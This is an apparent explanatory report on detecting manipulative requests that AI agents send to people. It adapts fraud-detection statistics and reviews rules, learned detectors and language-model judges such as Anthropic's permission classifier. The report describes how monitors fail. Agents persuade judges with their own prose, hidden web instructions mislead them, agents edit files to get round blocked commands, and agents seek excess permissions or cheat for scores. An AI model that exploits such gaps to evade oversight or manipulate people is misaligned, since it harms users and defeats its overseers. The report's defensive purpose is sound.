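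The example's base rate of 1 in 10,000 would be ordinary for payment fraud, but that does not make it likely for agents. Fraudsters attack payment systems because there is money in them, while an agent might mislead people because of confusion, an outsider's instructions or a flaw in its training. The payment figures are more useful as a warning about averages, because within one well-measured industry the share of payments that are fraudulent varies more than a hundredfold between payment types.

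### The nearest measurements from AI systems

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act in ways that don't reflect their values.

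One language model discarded conversations with little relevance, and a stronger one then rated the rest from none to severe. The most common severe problem was a potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two problems were rarer in severe form, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

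The rate varied widely by subject. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the conversations.

The 0.076% figure is the wrong input for the precision formula because, in the typical case it counts, a user sought confirmation and the assistant supplied it. That can do serious harm, but the assistant was not asking the user for anything. The study also rated the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone came to believe or do afterwards. Signs that a distorted belief had taken hold, such as actions based on it, appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. The first filter was designed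 to discard purely technical tool use, where an agent's request for an administrator password would normally appear.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents is closer in setting. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of coding trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for cases such as coherent scheming.

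If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 to 90,000 trajectories. This is not a base rate for manipulative requests either, because alerts are not confirmed cases and the monitor covers misaligned behaviour in general, such as getting around a restriction, most of which involves no message to a person. One trajectory may also contain dozens of requests or none.

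Even if all 1,000 alerts had been false and there had been only 20 million trajectories, the false-alarm rate at this severity would have been 0.005%, which is below the 0.008% needed for half of the alerts to be real in the one-million-request example. A monitor based on a language model can therefore raise very few alerts across a large volume of real work.

A low rate of false alarms doesn't show that a monitor catches most manipulation, since any monitor can avoid false alarms by flagging less. The best available evidence on what OpenAI's monitor catches is that it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. But employees can report only what they notice, so this evidence doesn't show how much unnoticed manipulation the monitor misses.

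These results and the earlier ones cannot be averaged into a base rate, because each describes a different behaviour in a different population. Abuse made up 17% of the tasks in the study of the RentAHuman marketplace, while Anthropic searched 481 million test transcripts and confirmed four break-ins. To estimate its own base rate, a company needs a sample of its own requests.

### Estimating a range from a company's own requests

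The share of requests that the monitor flags is a tempting substitute for the base rate, because it costs nothing to calculate. In the example, the monitor flags 0.408% of requests, about forty times the true rate of 0.01%. In principle, a company can correct for this. If m is the share flagged, then m = bd + (1 − b)f, and rearranging gives:

b = (m − f) / (d − f)

With the exact values, this returns 1 in 10,000. But when manipulation is much rarer than false alarms, a small error in the false-alarm rate f makes the estimate badly wrong. In the example, using 0.35% instead of the true 0.40% gives a base rate of 1 in 1,400, and using 0.41% gives a negative number.

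The same weakness affects prevalence studies that rely on a classifier. Sharma and colleagues' severe rate is reliable only if their classifier wrongly rates far fewer than 0.076% of conversations as severe. They found that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is good general agreement, but this measure counts a severe rating as a match even when the human chose moderate, so it is too coarse to confirm a rate below one in a thousand.

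People therefore have to examine some requests themselves, with the ticket and the agent's log beside them. The simplest method is to draw requests at random, including ones that the monitor did not flag. If reviewers find k manipulative requests among n, the estimate is p = k / n. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone might have moved it. Sharma and colleagues used the Wilson method, which works well for rare events. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

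(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 requests and find three that are manipulative. The estimated base rate is 1 in 3,300, but the interval runs from about 1 in 9,800 to 1 in 1,100. Over that range, the example monitor's precision is between 2% and 15%. Uncertainty about the detection rate matters little by comparison. Anthropic tested its classifier on only 52 dangerous actions, so the same method gives a range of 70% to 91% for the detection rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that range changes precision only from 1.7% to 2.2%.

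If reviewers find no manipulation in a sample, the base rate b could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no manipulation in n requests is (1 − b) to the power n, which drops below 5% once b exceeds about 3 / n. Finding none in 10,000 requests is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 1 in 3,300. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would need to examine 30,000 requests and find none.

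A method that takes less work also uses the monitor's alerts. Suppose reviewers check all 4,083 alerts from the example month and confirm the 83 real cases. They also examine 10,000 of the requests that the monitor passed. The monitor missed only 17 cases among almost a million passed requests, so the reviewers will probably find none. By the same rule, up to 3 in 10,000 of the passed requests could be manipulative, or about 300 in all. The total is then between 83 and about 380, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the passed requests. This puts the base rate between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 2,600.

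These intervals account only for random sampling error. If reviewers mistakenly label 1 in 1,000 harmless requests as manipulative, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten false positives, which would far outnumber a single real case. A second person should therefore check every apparent case. Missed cases are harder to find, because a well-made false reason may convince the reviewer just as it convinced the recipient. User complaints won't reliably reveal them either, since users in the Claude.ai study rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly than average.

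If an update leads 200 copies of one model to send the same misleading message, the 200 requests have one cause, and a formula that treats them as independent will give too narrow an interval. It helps to sample many different tasks and count distinct causes as well as requests. The estimate also becomes outdated. Sharma and colleagues found that, between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common in conversations on which users had given feedback, though they could not establish why.

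Until a company has its own sample, it can plan around a manipulation rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. This range is an assumption informed by payment fraud, and the true rate could lie outside it. If a monitor would be worth running even at 1 in 100,000, the company can start using it while collecting better data, but a monitor that would be worth running only at 1 in 1,000 is a risky choice.

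### Raising the base rate by splitting requests

A company can't easily change how common manipulation is, but it can choose where reviewers look. Card payments show how much this could help. According to EBA figures, remote payments make up 18% of all card payments by number but about 83% of card fraud, so checking only remote payments would still cover most of the fraud.

Suppose requests divide in the same proportions. The higher-risk group might contain requests for passwords, payments and lasting permissions. It would include 180,000 of the month's million requests and 83 of the 100 manipulative ones.

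| Group | Requests | Manipulative | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 180,000 | 83 | 69 | 720 | 9% |
| Lower risk | 820,000 | 17 | 14 | 3,280 | 0.4% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

The split helps only if reviewers treat the two groups differently, since together the groups produce the same alerts as before. If reviewers read only the higher-risk alerts, they read 789 instead of 4,083, or about a fifth, and still find 69 of the 83 cases that the monitor catches. However, they then miss 31 of the 100 manipulative requests instead of 17.

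A second split can raise the rate again. Card fraud rates in the EEA were about seventeen times higher when the other party was outside the area than for domestic payments. A company might similarly separate out requests to people who have never dealt with the agent before. If that split were as sharp as the first and independent of it, the highest-risk group would contain about 32,400 requests. The monitor would raise about 186 alerts in that group, of which 57 would be real, a precision of 31%. But each further split also means missing more manipulation, and 43 of the 100 manipulative requests would now escape.

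Some groups are so risky that few alerts about them would be false alarms. The PSR found that nearly 11% of the payments received by one small firm, Guavapay, were scams. At that rate, 96% of the example monitor's alerts would be real. Smaller firms as a group received 48% of scam payments but 10% of consumer payments. An agent with several confirmed cases of manipulation might also be risky enough to justify having a person read every request it sends.

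Anthropic already splits traffic in a similar way for its coding agent. A classifier checks riskier steps, such as shell commands, web fetches and changes to files outside the user's project. It does not check file reads, file searches or edits inside the project, where version control records changes.

The numbers for requests assume that the monitor flags 0.4% of harmless requests in every group, which is probably optimistic. Honest requests for passwords look more like manipulation than honest questions about file names do, so the false-alarm rate may be highest where manipulation is most common. If that rate were 1% in the higher-risk group, precision there would fall from 9% to about 4%. A company should therefore measure false alarms separately in each group.

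Manipulation can also go unnoticed in a low-risk group. The EBA suggests that card fraudsters take advantage of small payments, which may be exempt from strong authentication. An agent could do something similar without planning to, if training rewards it for requests that go through quickly. Sorting should be based on the permissions an agent already holds as well as the request itself, and reviewers should keep reading a random sample of the low-risk group.

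## Choosing between rules, learned detectors and language-model judges

Once a company has a rough base rate and has sorted its agents' requests by risk, it has to decide how to screen them. It can use rules and learned detectors, as banks have for decades, or language-model judges. A judge is a language model instructed to read a request and its context and decide whether to flag it. Most of the evidence on judges comes from software that checks the actions of coding agents.

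### One request, three detectors

The migration agent's message shows how rules, learned detectors and language-model judges differ: "I need the administrator password to finish the migration tonight. No other account can export the records." The ticket lets the agent read the old database and sets no deadline. The log shows one failed login with the read-only account.

A rule might flag any request for an administrator password when the task does not include administrator access. It would flag the request even if the agent had spent two hours trying every other account, because the rule does not check what the agent has tried.

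A learned detector combines several pieces of evidence. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, starts from baseline odds and multiplies them by a number for each feature it finds. In an invented example, the baseline odds of manipulation are 1 to 9,999. Asking for a password multiplies the odds by 20, stating a deadline that isn't in the ticket by 4, writing to a recipient the agent has never contacted by 3, and asking after only one failed attempt by 3. A request with all four features has odds of 720 to 9,999, a probability of about 7%. Training finds the multipliers that best fit requests people have already labelled, so nobody sets them by hand.

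A language-model judge takes the message, the ticket and the log as input. It might flag that one failed login doesn't support the claim about other accounts, and that nobody asked for the work to be finished tonight. It can do this without anyone writing a rule about failed logins or collecting training examples of them.

Suppose the agent instead writes, "Could you give my account the same rights as yours on the old database?" A rule that matches the word "password" won't flag this. The learned detector gives it a lower score unless one of its features covers account rights. A judge will probably classify it as a request for administrator access, since the recipient is an administrator. But a good excuse may also lead the judge to let a request through, which never happens with a rule.

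| | Rules | Learned detector | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Almost instant | Milliseconds, once the features are ready | Often seconds |
| Explanation | The condition that the request met | A score, which is hard to explain if the model is complex | A written reason, which may not be the real cause of the verdict |
| Labelled cases | None to write a rule, some to test it | Many, both manipulative and harmless | None to start, some to test it |
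| New tactics | Missed until someone writes a new rule | Missed if they look unlike past cases | Sometimes recognised from their meaning |
| Upkeep | Old rules accumulate and interact | Regular retraining | Retesting after each change of model or instructions |

Speed matters less when checking agents' requests than when checking payments. A large bank may need 10 to 100 fraud predictions a second, each within milliseconds, according to Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*. A million requests a month is about 0.4 a second, and a person needs several seconds to read each one anyway.

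The need for labels matters more, because companies have so few confirmed cases. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) developed judges using only synthetic examples of agents deceiving people, and found that choosing among simple prompts worked as well as much more extensive tuning.

### What banks have learned from rules and models

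*Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) divides statistical methods into supervised and unsupervised ones. A supervised method learns from examples of both fraud and legitimate activity, so it needs trustworthy labels and can find only the kinds of fraud that have happened before. An unsupervised method models normal behaviour and flags the largest departures from it. For example, some customers use one card only for petrol, so a different purchase on that card stands out even if the bank has never seen a similar fraud.

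A company with no confirmed cases of manipulation could start with an unsupervised method that flags unusual requests. If a coding agent has only ever asked people to run tests and now asks someone to make a phone call, the request is worth checking. But new projects also produce unusual requests. Bolton and Hand stress that statistics alone can seldom establish fraud, and they treat a high score as a reason to investigate.

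Another problem with supervised methods is that any fraud nobody noticed enters the training data labelled "legitimate". Rare cases are also hard to learn from. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* describes several ways to even out the numbers, such as dropping many of the legitimate payments, repeating the fraudulent ones, or creating artificial frauds by averaging similar real ones. But repeating a confirmed case, whether a fraud or a manipulative request, adds no information, and a model may memorise the few cases it has.

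Better features can help a lot when labels do exist. Wedge and colleagues worked with the Spanish bank BBVA, which gave them about 900 million card transactions. Their software built features automatically by stacking simple operations. For instance, it might extract the hour of each payment and then average the hours for each card to find the time of day when the customer usually shops. The software produced more than 230 features for a random forest.

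With each system set to catch at least 89% of fraud, the bank's existing system reached 12% precision. A random forest that saw only the current payment reached 19%, and one that also saw the card's history reached 41%. Since both were the same type of model, the improvement came from the history. When the threshold gave more weight to large payments, the precision of the model with history fell to about 22%, but it still raised 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's system.

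The comparison is more useful than the 41%. The test used only cards that had suffered fraud, so about 2.3% of the payments were fraudulent, against roughly 0.012% in the full data. The new system flagged 3% of legitimate payments. If it flagged the same share across all cards, its precision would be about 0.4%. Cards with no fraud might produce fewer false alarms, but the test did not measure that.

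Old history was nearly as useful as fresh history. When the software updated its features only every 35 days, precision fell from 41% to 36%. A request monitor would need more frequent updates, because an agent can collect a dangerous set of permissions within a week.

Rules are easy to add but hard to remove safely. *ARMS*, a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, explains that a rule can start out accurate and end up flagging only legitimate payments as fraudsters change their methods. Testing each rule separately doesn't show which ones to drop. One rule may work well only on payments that higher-priority rules don't apply to, and another may put customers on a blacklist that other rules use.

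Feedzai therefore searched for sets of rules that worked well together, using past payments from two online merchants. At one merchant, it could switch off about half of nearly 200 rules and keep at least 95% of the original detection rate. At the other, which had up to 90 rules, it could switch off about four-fifths and keep false alarms low. Neither result comes from live use, and the labels were incomplete. The merchant with more rules had automatically declined about 14 times as many payments as it had confirmed as fraud, and nobody had checked most of the declined payments.

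Despite this clutter, banks keep rules alongside their models. A rule can take effect the day an investigator spots a new trick, long before there are enough cases to retrain a model, and some rules are business requirements that no model may override. Rules also turn a model's score into a decision. When Feedzai switched off every optional rule at the merchant with nearly 200, the system missed too much fraud, though some of those rules may have been turning the model's score into decisions.

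A model is harder to work around than a fixed limit. *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications* (Becker, Volinsky and Wilks, 2009) describes early systems at the telephone company AT&T that raised an alert after a certain number of calls of a certain average length to one country within an hour. Fraudsters kept their calls short at first, and could work out the limit by watching when the company cut them off. But an outdated rule can still be useful, because, as Bolton and Hand point out, new criminals keep arriving who don't know about the old detectors and trigger them.

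### Seven rules on a marketplace for human labour

The closest test of rules on agents' requests to people is Mehta and Deshkumar's study of RentAHuman.ai. On 20 February 2026 they downloaded all 303 publicly visible tasks and used the poster's account code to identify how each had been submitted. Of these, 204 came through the website and 99 through programmatic channels. The programmatic group included 52 tasks from the site's ordinary programming interface and 47 from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. More posts could have been automated, because software that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary visitor.

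Two people labelled every task independently as relevant to security or not, and then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse.

| Class of abuse | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phone a public library and report its opening hours |
| Fraudulent accounts | 8 | Create Gmail and Google Voice accounts at $12–15 each, with up to 100 places |
| Social-media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1, with 500 places |
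| Referral fraud | 5 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link and pass its identity check |
| Impersonation | 4 | Pose as a software engineer in job interviews and daily meetings for $60 an hour |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | Assist with a login code for $60 |

Most of these tasks involve abuse but not manipulation, because the worker can see what the job is. Someone who creates a hundred email accounts for a stranger may not know what the accounts are for, but the message has not necessarily misled them.

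Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven rules using keywords and numerical limits. A task can break several rules, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Rule | Flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Many places at a low price | 35 | 1 |
| Payment or contact outside the site | 18 | 0 |
| Words about creating accounts | 8 | 0 |
| Paid follows on social media | 5 | 0 |
| Shared passwords or logins | 4 | 0 |
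| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 | 0 |
| One-time passcodes | 1 | 0 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 1 |

According to the paper, writing the rules after the labels prevented circularity. That order largely kept the rules from influencing the labels, but the labels could still have influenced the rules, because people who have just sorted 303 tasks know what the abusive ones look like and can easily write conditions that fit them. A fair test would run the same rules on tasks posted the following month.

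The counts don't agree either. The rules reportedly caught 51 abusive tasks, but the six classes add up to only 35, and two tasks appear in two classes, so there may be only 33 different ones. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If only 35 tasks were abusive and the other 16 were harmless, the rules raised 17 false alarms among 268 harmless tasks, a rate of 6.3% instead of 0.4%.

The reported agreement between the two labellers has a similar problem. The paper gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, but it also reports 24 disagreements. With 303 tasks, of which each labeller marked about 17% as abusive, 24 disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.72.

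Even at face value, the result depends on how common abuse was. Suppose the rules caught every abusive request and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. With 1 request in 6 abusive, as here, precision would be 98%. It would fall to about 20% at 1 in 1,000 and about 2.5% at 1 in 10,000. The 0.4% figure is also uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. The Wilson method gives a range of 0.07% to 2.2%, which puts precision between 4% and 59% if 1 request in 1,000 is abusive.

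The posters also weren't trying to avoid detection. Mehta and Deshkumar expect that a careful poster could avoid it by rewording a task, keeping contact on the site or splitting a large job into small ones. Still, the most productive rule relied on a task's structure, not its wording. A similar rule for an office could count how many people receive the same request, which an agent can't disguise by rewording it.

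### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

In March 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of its language-model judge for coding agents. The judge uses more than twenty written rules about what to block, such as disabling logs or sending internal data outside the company, and a list of exceptions. This blurs the boundary between rules and judges, because people still write the conditions but a model decides whether an action meets them.

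Every action that needs checking goes through a fast filter first. A language model reads the session and answers whether to block the action, yes or no, in a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces. It is instructed to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the action proceeds. If it answers yes, the same model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the two readings, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first.

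| | Harmless actions flagged (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data-theft attempts missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the earlier example of a million requests a month, 100 of them manipulative, the fast filter alone would catch about 93 and raise 85,000 false alarms. Adding the reasoning step would cut the false alarms to 4,000 but catch only 83 manipulative requests. No team could have read 85,000 alerts a month, so the ten lost cases would probably have gone unnoticed anyway.

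In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classed an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). That does not obviously permit a forced update, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

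### A harder test of the same system

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's system on cases where consent is unclear. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four kinds of work on software infrastructure. Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves something open, such as which items the agent may touch or how much damage a mistake could do. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared the system's decision on each with the correct one.

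The system let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own test. Part of the difference arises because the classifier never checks edits to files inside the project, which made up about 37% of the actions. In cleanup tasks, agents tended to edit a file to get the same effect when the usual command was unavailable, and the system missed 93% of the actions it should have blocked.

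The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it checked, so coverage is only part of the explanation. It blocked about 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised.

Ji and colleagues say the two sets of results don't contradict each other because they reflect different workloads. Anthropic measured false alarms on everyday actions, most of them plainly harmless. Every AmPermBench prompt requires judging how far the user's consent extends, and most of the misses Anthropic examined came from getting that judgment wrong. In Anthropic's later tests, the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands planted in a study with 1,053 paid testers and 93% of a set of synthetic attacks. Anthropic changed the classifier along the way, but the range in detection rates, from 19% to 93%, reflects differences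 in the test cases as much as in the system.

Agents' requests to people may resemble the cases in AmPermBench more than everyday actions, since an agent often asks because it is unclear what it is allowed to do. The 83% detection rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate in the million-request example could therefore be much too optimistic.

### When the text can persuade the judge

Before the classifier reads a session, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the tool results, leaving only what the user wrote and what the agent tried to do. Anthropic argues that the agent might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. Removing the tool results also keeps out any instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page.

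Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. When it was given the agent's messages and the tool results, it became worse at spotting overeager actions. When it was given the agent's actions without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

*No One Monitor Fits All* compared five monitoring strategies across five models and found a similar weakness. On tasks where agents cheated to get a better score, their reasoning could mislead the judge. The best average results came from "blind debate", in which the judge reads the arguments of models debating the case but never sees the record of the agent's work. The benefit depended heavily on the judge. GPT-5 did well enough by reading the record directly, while blind debate raised GPT-4o's score by 0.31 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfectly separating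 good from bad gets 1. Both models are now old. Newer judges may be harder to mislead, but newer agents probably write more persuasively too.

Designers can't simply hide the agent's prose from a request monitor, because the monitor has to examine that prose. Without it, the migration message becomes "asks for the administrator password", and an honest request looks the same as a dishonest one. The monitor also needs the tool results to check whether the stated reason is true.

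### Checking each claim against the records

One way out is to separate reading the message from judging it. A language model first lists the factual claims in the request without deciding whether to flag it. Software then looks up the records that bear on each claim, and a model compares the two. The final judge receives the thing requested, the user's instructions and the results of the comparison, but not the message itself. For the migration request, the results might look like this, again with invented details:

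| Claim | Record | What the record shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The migration is unfinished | Both databases | Some records exist only in the old one | Supported |
| It has to finish tonight | Ticket and user's messages | No deadline | Unsupported |
| No other account can export the records | The database's list of account rights | The read-only account can export | Contradicted |
| The task requires the administrator password | Ticket | The agent may only read the old database | Goes beyond the task |

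The final judge does not receive the agent's explanation of why tonight is so important. The table also gives a reviewer something specific to verify, unlike a general verdict of "suspicious".

There seem to be no published error rates for this kind of check on agents' requests. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which strengthened its classifier in 2026 by giving it facts from the computer system, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic also added rules about where data may go. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research on synthetic attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. The test can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the rules.

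The user's instructions can reveal a problem with an agent's action even when the agent gives no reason for it. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked the attempt because the role did not match the request.

The check also needs reliable sources. If a web page told the agent that only administrators can export records, the log can show that the agent read this, but not that it is true. The deadline in the ticket might be one the agent added an hour earlier. The check should therefore rely on sources the agent can't edit, such as the database's list of rights, and note who wrote each entry in any other source.

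The model that extracts the claims still reads the agent's prose, so the prose could mislead it too, but the damage is limited because the model only extracts claims. If it has to quote the words behind each claim, ordinary software can confirm that the quotations appear in the message. Omissions are harder to detect, and a cleverly written request might lead the model to skip the one false statement.

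Some manipulation contains no false statements. In the website example, Tom could have received only true reasons and still not known that the agent could change the site's code. To catch this, the monitor has to supply the missing fact. Checking for false claims also misses flattery and pressure, and some statements, such as a supplier's announcement of new bank details, can't be checked against any internal record.

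The more claims a request contains, the more likely it is to trigger a false alarm. If the check wrongly marks 1% of true claims as contradicted and an honest request contains three, about 3% of honest requests will trigger an alert, more than seven times the 0.4% in the million-request example. To stay at 0.4%, the check could wrongly mark only about 1 true claim in 750. Unsupported claims will be common, because people often set deadlines in conversations that nobody records. It would be safer to raise an alert only for a contradicted claim, or for an unsupported one in a request that could do serious damage.

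### Combining detectors

Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests is manipulative. A set of rules and a language-model judge each catch 83% of manipulative requests and flag 0.4% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the system flags a request when either one does, it catches 97% of manipulative requests but flags 0.8% of harmless ones, so its precision is about 1%. If both have to agree, it catches 69% of manipulative requests and flags 0.0016% of harmless ones, which raises precision to 81%.

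The real gain would be smaller, because both detectors would flag an honest request for a password. Two judges that use the same model and read the same text will share even more of their mistakes. Detectors work best together when they use different evidence, such as a rule that counts recipients and a judge that checks claims. A company could let a few rules raise alerts on their own when an agent holds a combination of permissions that no agent should ever have, and require detectors to agree before raising any other alert.

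A learned detector could later replace some of this work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared two models at deciding which permissions a task needs. One was RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, trained on labelled examples. The other was Claude Haiku, given a few examples in its prompt. The trained model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks and Haiku in 11%. But if a company accepted having fewer than 84% of tasks run without human help, the trained model could be set to leave less risk than Haiku without interrupting more tasks. The paper also favours the trained model for detectors that only observe, such as a monitor that sends alerts to reviewers.

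Labels are easier to get for that problem, because someone who understands a task can write down the permissions it needs. Nobody can produce real manipulative requests on demand. A company will therefore probably have to start with rules and a judge, then train a detector once its reviewers have confirmed enough cases.

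## Setting the threshold from costs and reviewers' time

Most detectors can give each request a score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be before a reviewer looks at the request. A lower threshold catches more manipulation but takes more of the reviewers' time and delays more honest work. The right threshold also depends on how much harm a missed case would do, so the detector's test results aren't enough to set it.

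### When a request is worth reviewing

A company should flag a request when the loss it can expect to prevent is larger than the cost of checking:

p × L > C

Reviewing a request is worthwhile when p > C / L, where p is the probability that the request is manipulative, L is the loss that the review would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the review, including any delay.

Suppose a review costs $5. If an agent asks for a database password and a review could prevent a $50,000 loss, the request is worth reviewing whenever the probability of manipulation is above 1 in 10,000. If the agent asks someone to approve a $20 purchase, the probability has to be above 1 in 4. A single threshold would either waste reviewers' time on small purchases or let dangerous requests through.

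L is the harm multiplied by the chance that the person would comply and by the share of the harm that a review averts. It is usually smaller than the harm because some people would refuse the request anyway, and a review can come too late or fail to change the person's mind. For warnings, Smith and colleagues offer a rough guide to the share averted. In their experiment, people who saw live explanations of the agent's tactics shifted their beliefs 78% less than people who did not.

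A detector that answers only yes or no has a built-in threshold that the company can't adjust. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) had language models judge whether AI assistants were manipulating simulated users. With yes-or-no answers, the models raised almost no false alarms but missed 73% of the malicious assistants. When the models gave scores from 0 to 10, a threshold of 2 reduced the misses to 20%. Pi and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on their own data, so it may do worse on new cases.

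### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule works only if the detector that produces p is calibrated, and many detectors are not. When a calibrated detector gives many requests a probability of 2%, about 2 in 100 of them turn out to be manipulative.

Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, compared a detector's scores with the outcomes for 2.4 million cards over 15 days. Of all the cards, 0.13% were fraudulent. The share was 0.35% among cards that scored about 0.5, 23% among those above 0.95, and 62% among those above 0.99. A bank that read the scores as probabilities would expect at least 95% of the cards scoring above 0.95 to be fraudulent, rather than 23%.

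Such gaps can arise because developers often train detectors on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate cases. The model's scores then reflect a population in which half of all cases are fraudulent. If that is the only problem, multiplying the odds by b / (1 − b), where b is the true base rate, corrects the scores. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the corrected odds are 19 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1 in 530.

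No such formula exists for a language-model judge that outputs "90% sure". The company has to sort past requests into bands by score, have reviewers label a sample from each band, and use the share of real cases in that sample as the band's probability. The bands will have to be wide at first because real cases are so rare.

### Why accuracy and the area under the curve mislead

Accuracy, the share of all requests that a detector classifies correctly, is almost useless here. If 1 in 10,000 requests is manipulative, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. The monitor in the million-request example catches 83 manipulative requests a month, but its accuracy is lower, at 99.6%, because it makes about 4,017 mistakes.

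Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulative request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But AUC measures the ranking of all requests, while reviewers see only those with the highest scores.

A detector could rank all 100 manipulative requests just below the 10,000 most suspicious-looking harmless ones. Its AUC would be 0.99, but a team that read the top 4,000 requests would find none of the manipulative ones. A second detector could put 50 manipulative requests at the top and scatter the other 50 at random. Its AUC would be only about 0.75, but half of its top 100 requests would be manipulative.

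### Reading only the most suspicious requests

If reviewers can check only a fixed number of requests each day, the company can rank the day's requests and send reviewers the top k, where k is the daily alert budget. The natural measure of success is precision among those k, which the company can calculate from the reviewers' findings without knowing what the monitor missed.

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) argue for this measure because AUC and measures of financial loss both ignore how little investigators can check. They tested it on two sets of online payments by European cardholders, more than 75 million payments in total. The first set had about 22 million payments from September 2013 to January 2014, of which 0.19% were fraudulent, and the second had about 55 million from August 2014 to May 2015, of which 0.24% were fraudulent. They assumed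 that investigators could check 100 cards a day, in line with their industrial partner's practice.

They counted cards as well as payments. Investigators check a card's recent payments together, so five alerts about one card amount to one check and one discovery.

The main experiment compared ways to train the detector. Investigators label a few payments within a day, but only ones that already looked suspicious. The other labels arrive later, after customers have had time to dispute payments. The researchers trained one model on the investigators' recent findings and another on the older payments, and averaged the two scores. The table gives the results for 2014–15, with the older labels delayed by one week.

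| What the detector learned from | Precision among top payments | Precision among the 100 cards checked | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings and older payments, in separate models | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' findings only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| All payments of the past week, with perfect labels | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Findings and older payments, in one model | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Older payments only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |

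The detector trained on perfect labels, which no bank could have in practice, had the best AUC but only the third-best precision. The detector trained only on investigators' findings had the worst AUC but the second-best precision. It ranked ordinary payments badly because its training data included few of them, but it was trained on the kind of suspicious case that reaches an investigator. This suggests that, for a company monitoring agents, a modest number of careful verdicts on alerts could be more useful than a large archive of requests that nobody questioned.

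Precision also depends on how much fraud there is to find. The 37% is an average of daily precision, which had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points and rose and fell with the number of fraudulent cards. The researchers therefore also divide each day's precision by the highest precision possible that day. If 50 cards are fraudulent and investigators find 40 of them in 100 checks, precision is 40%. The highest possible precision was 50%, so the adjusted score is 80%.

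This matters even more for rare manipulation. A hundred manipulative requests a month is about three a day, so a reviewer who checks 100 requests a day can't exceed a precision of about 3%, even with a perfect ranking. The adjusted score would be fairer, but it requires the true number of cases, which a company may never learn.

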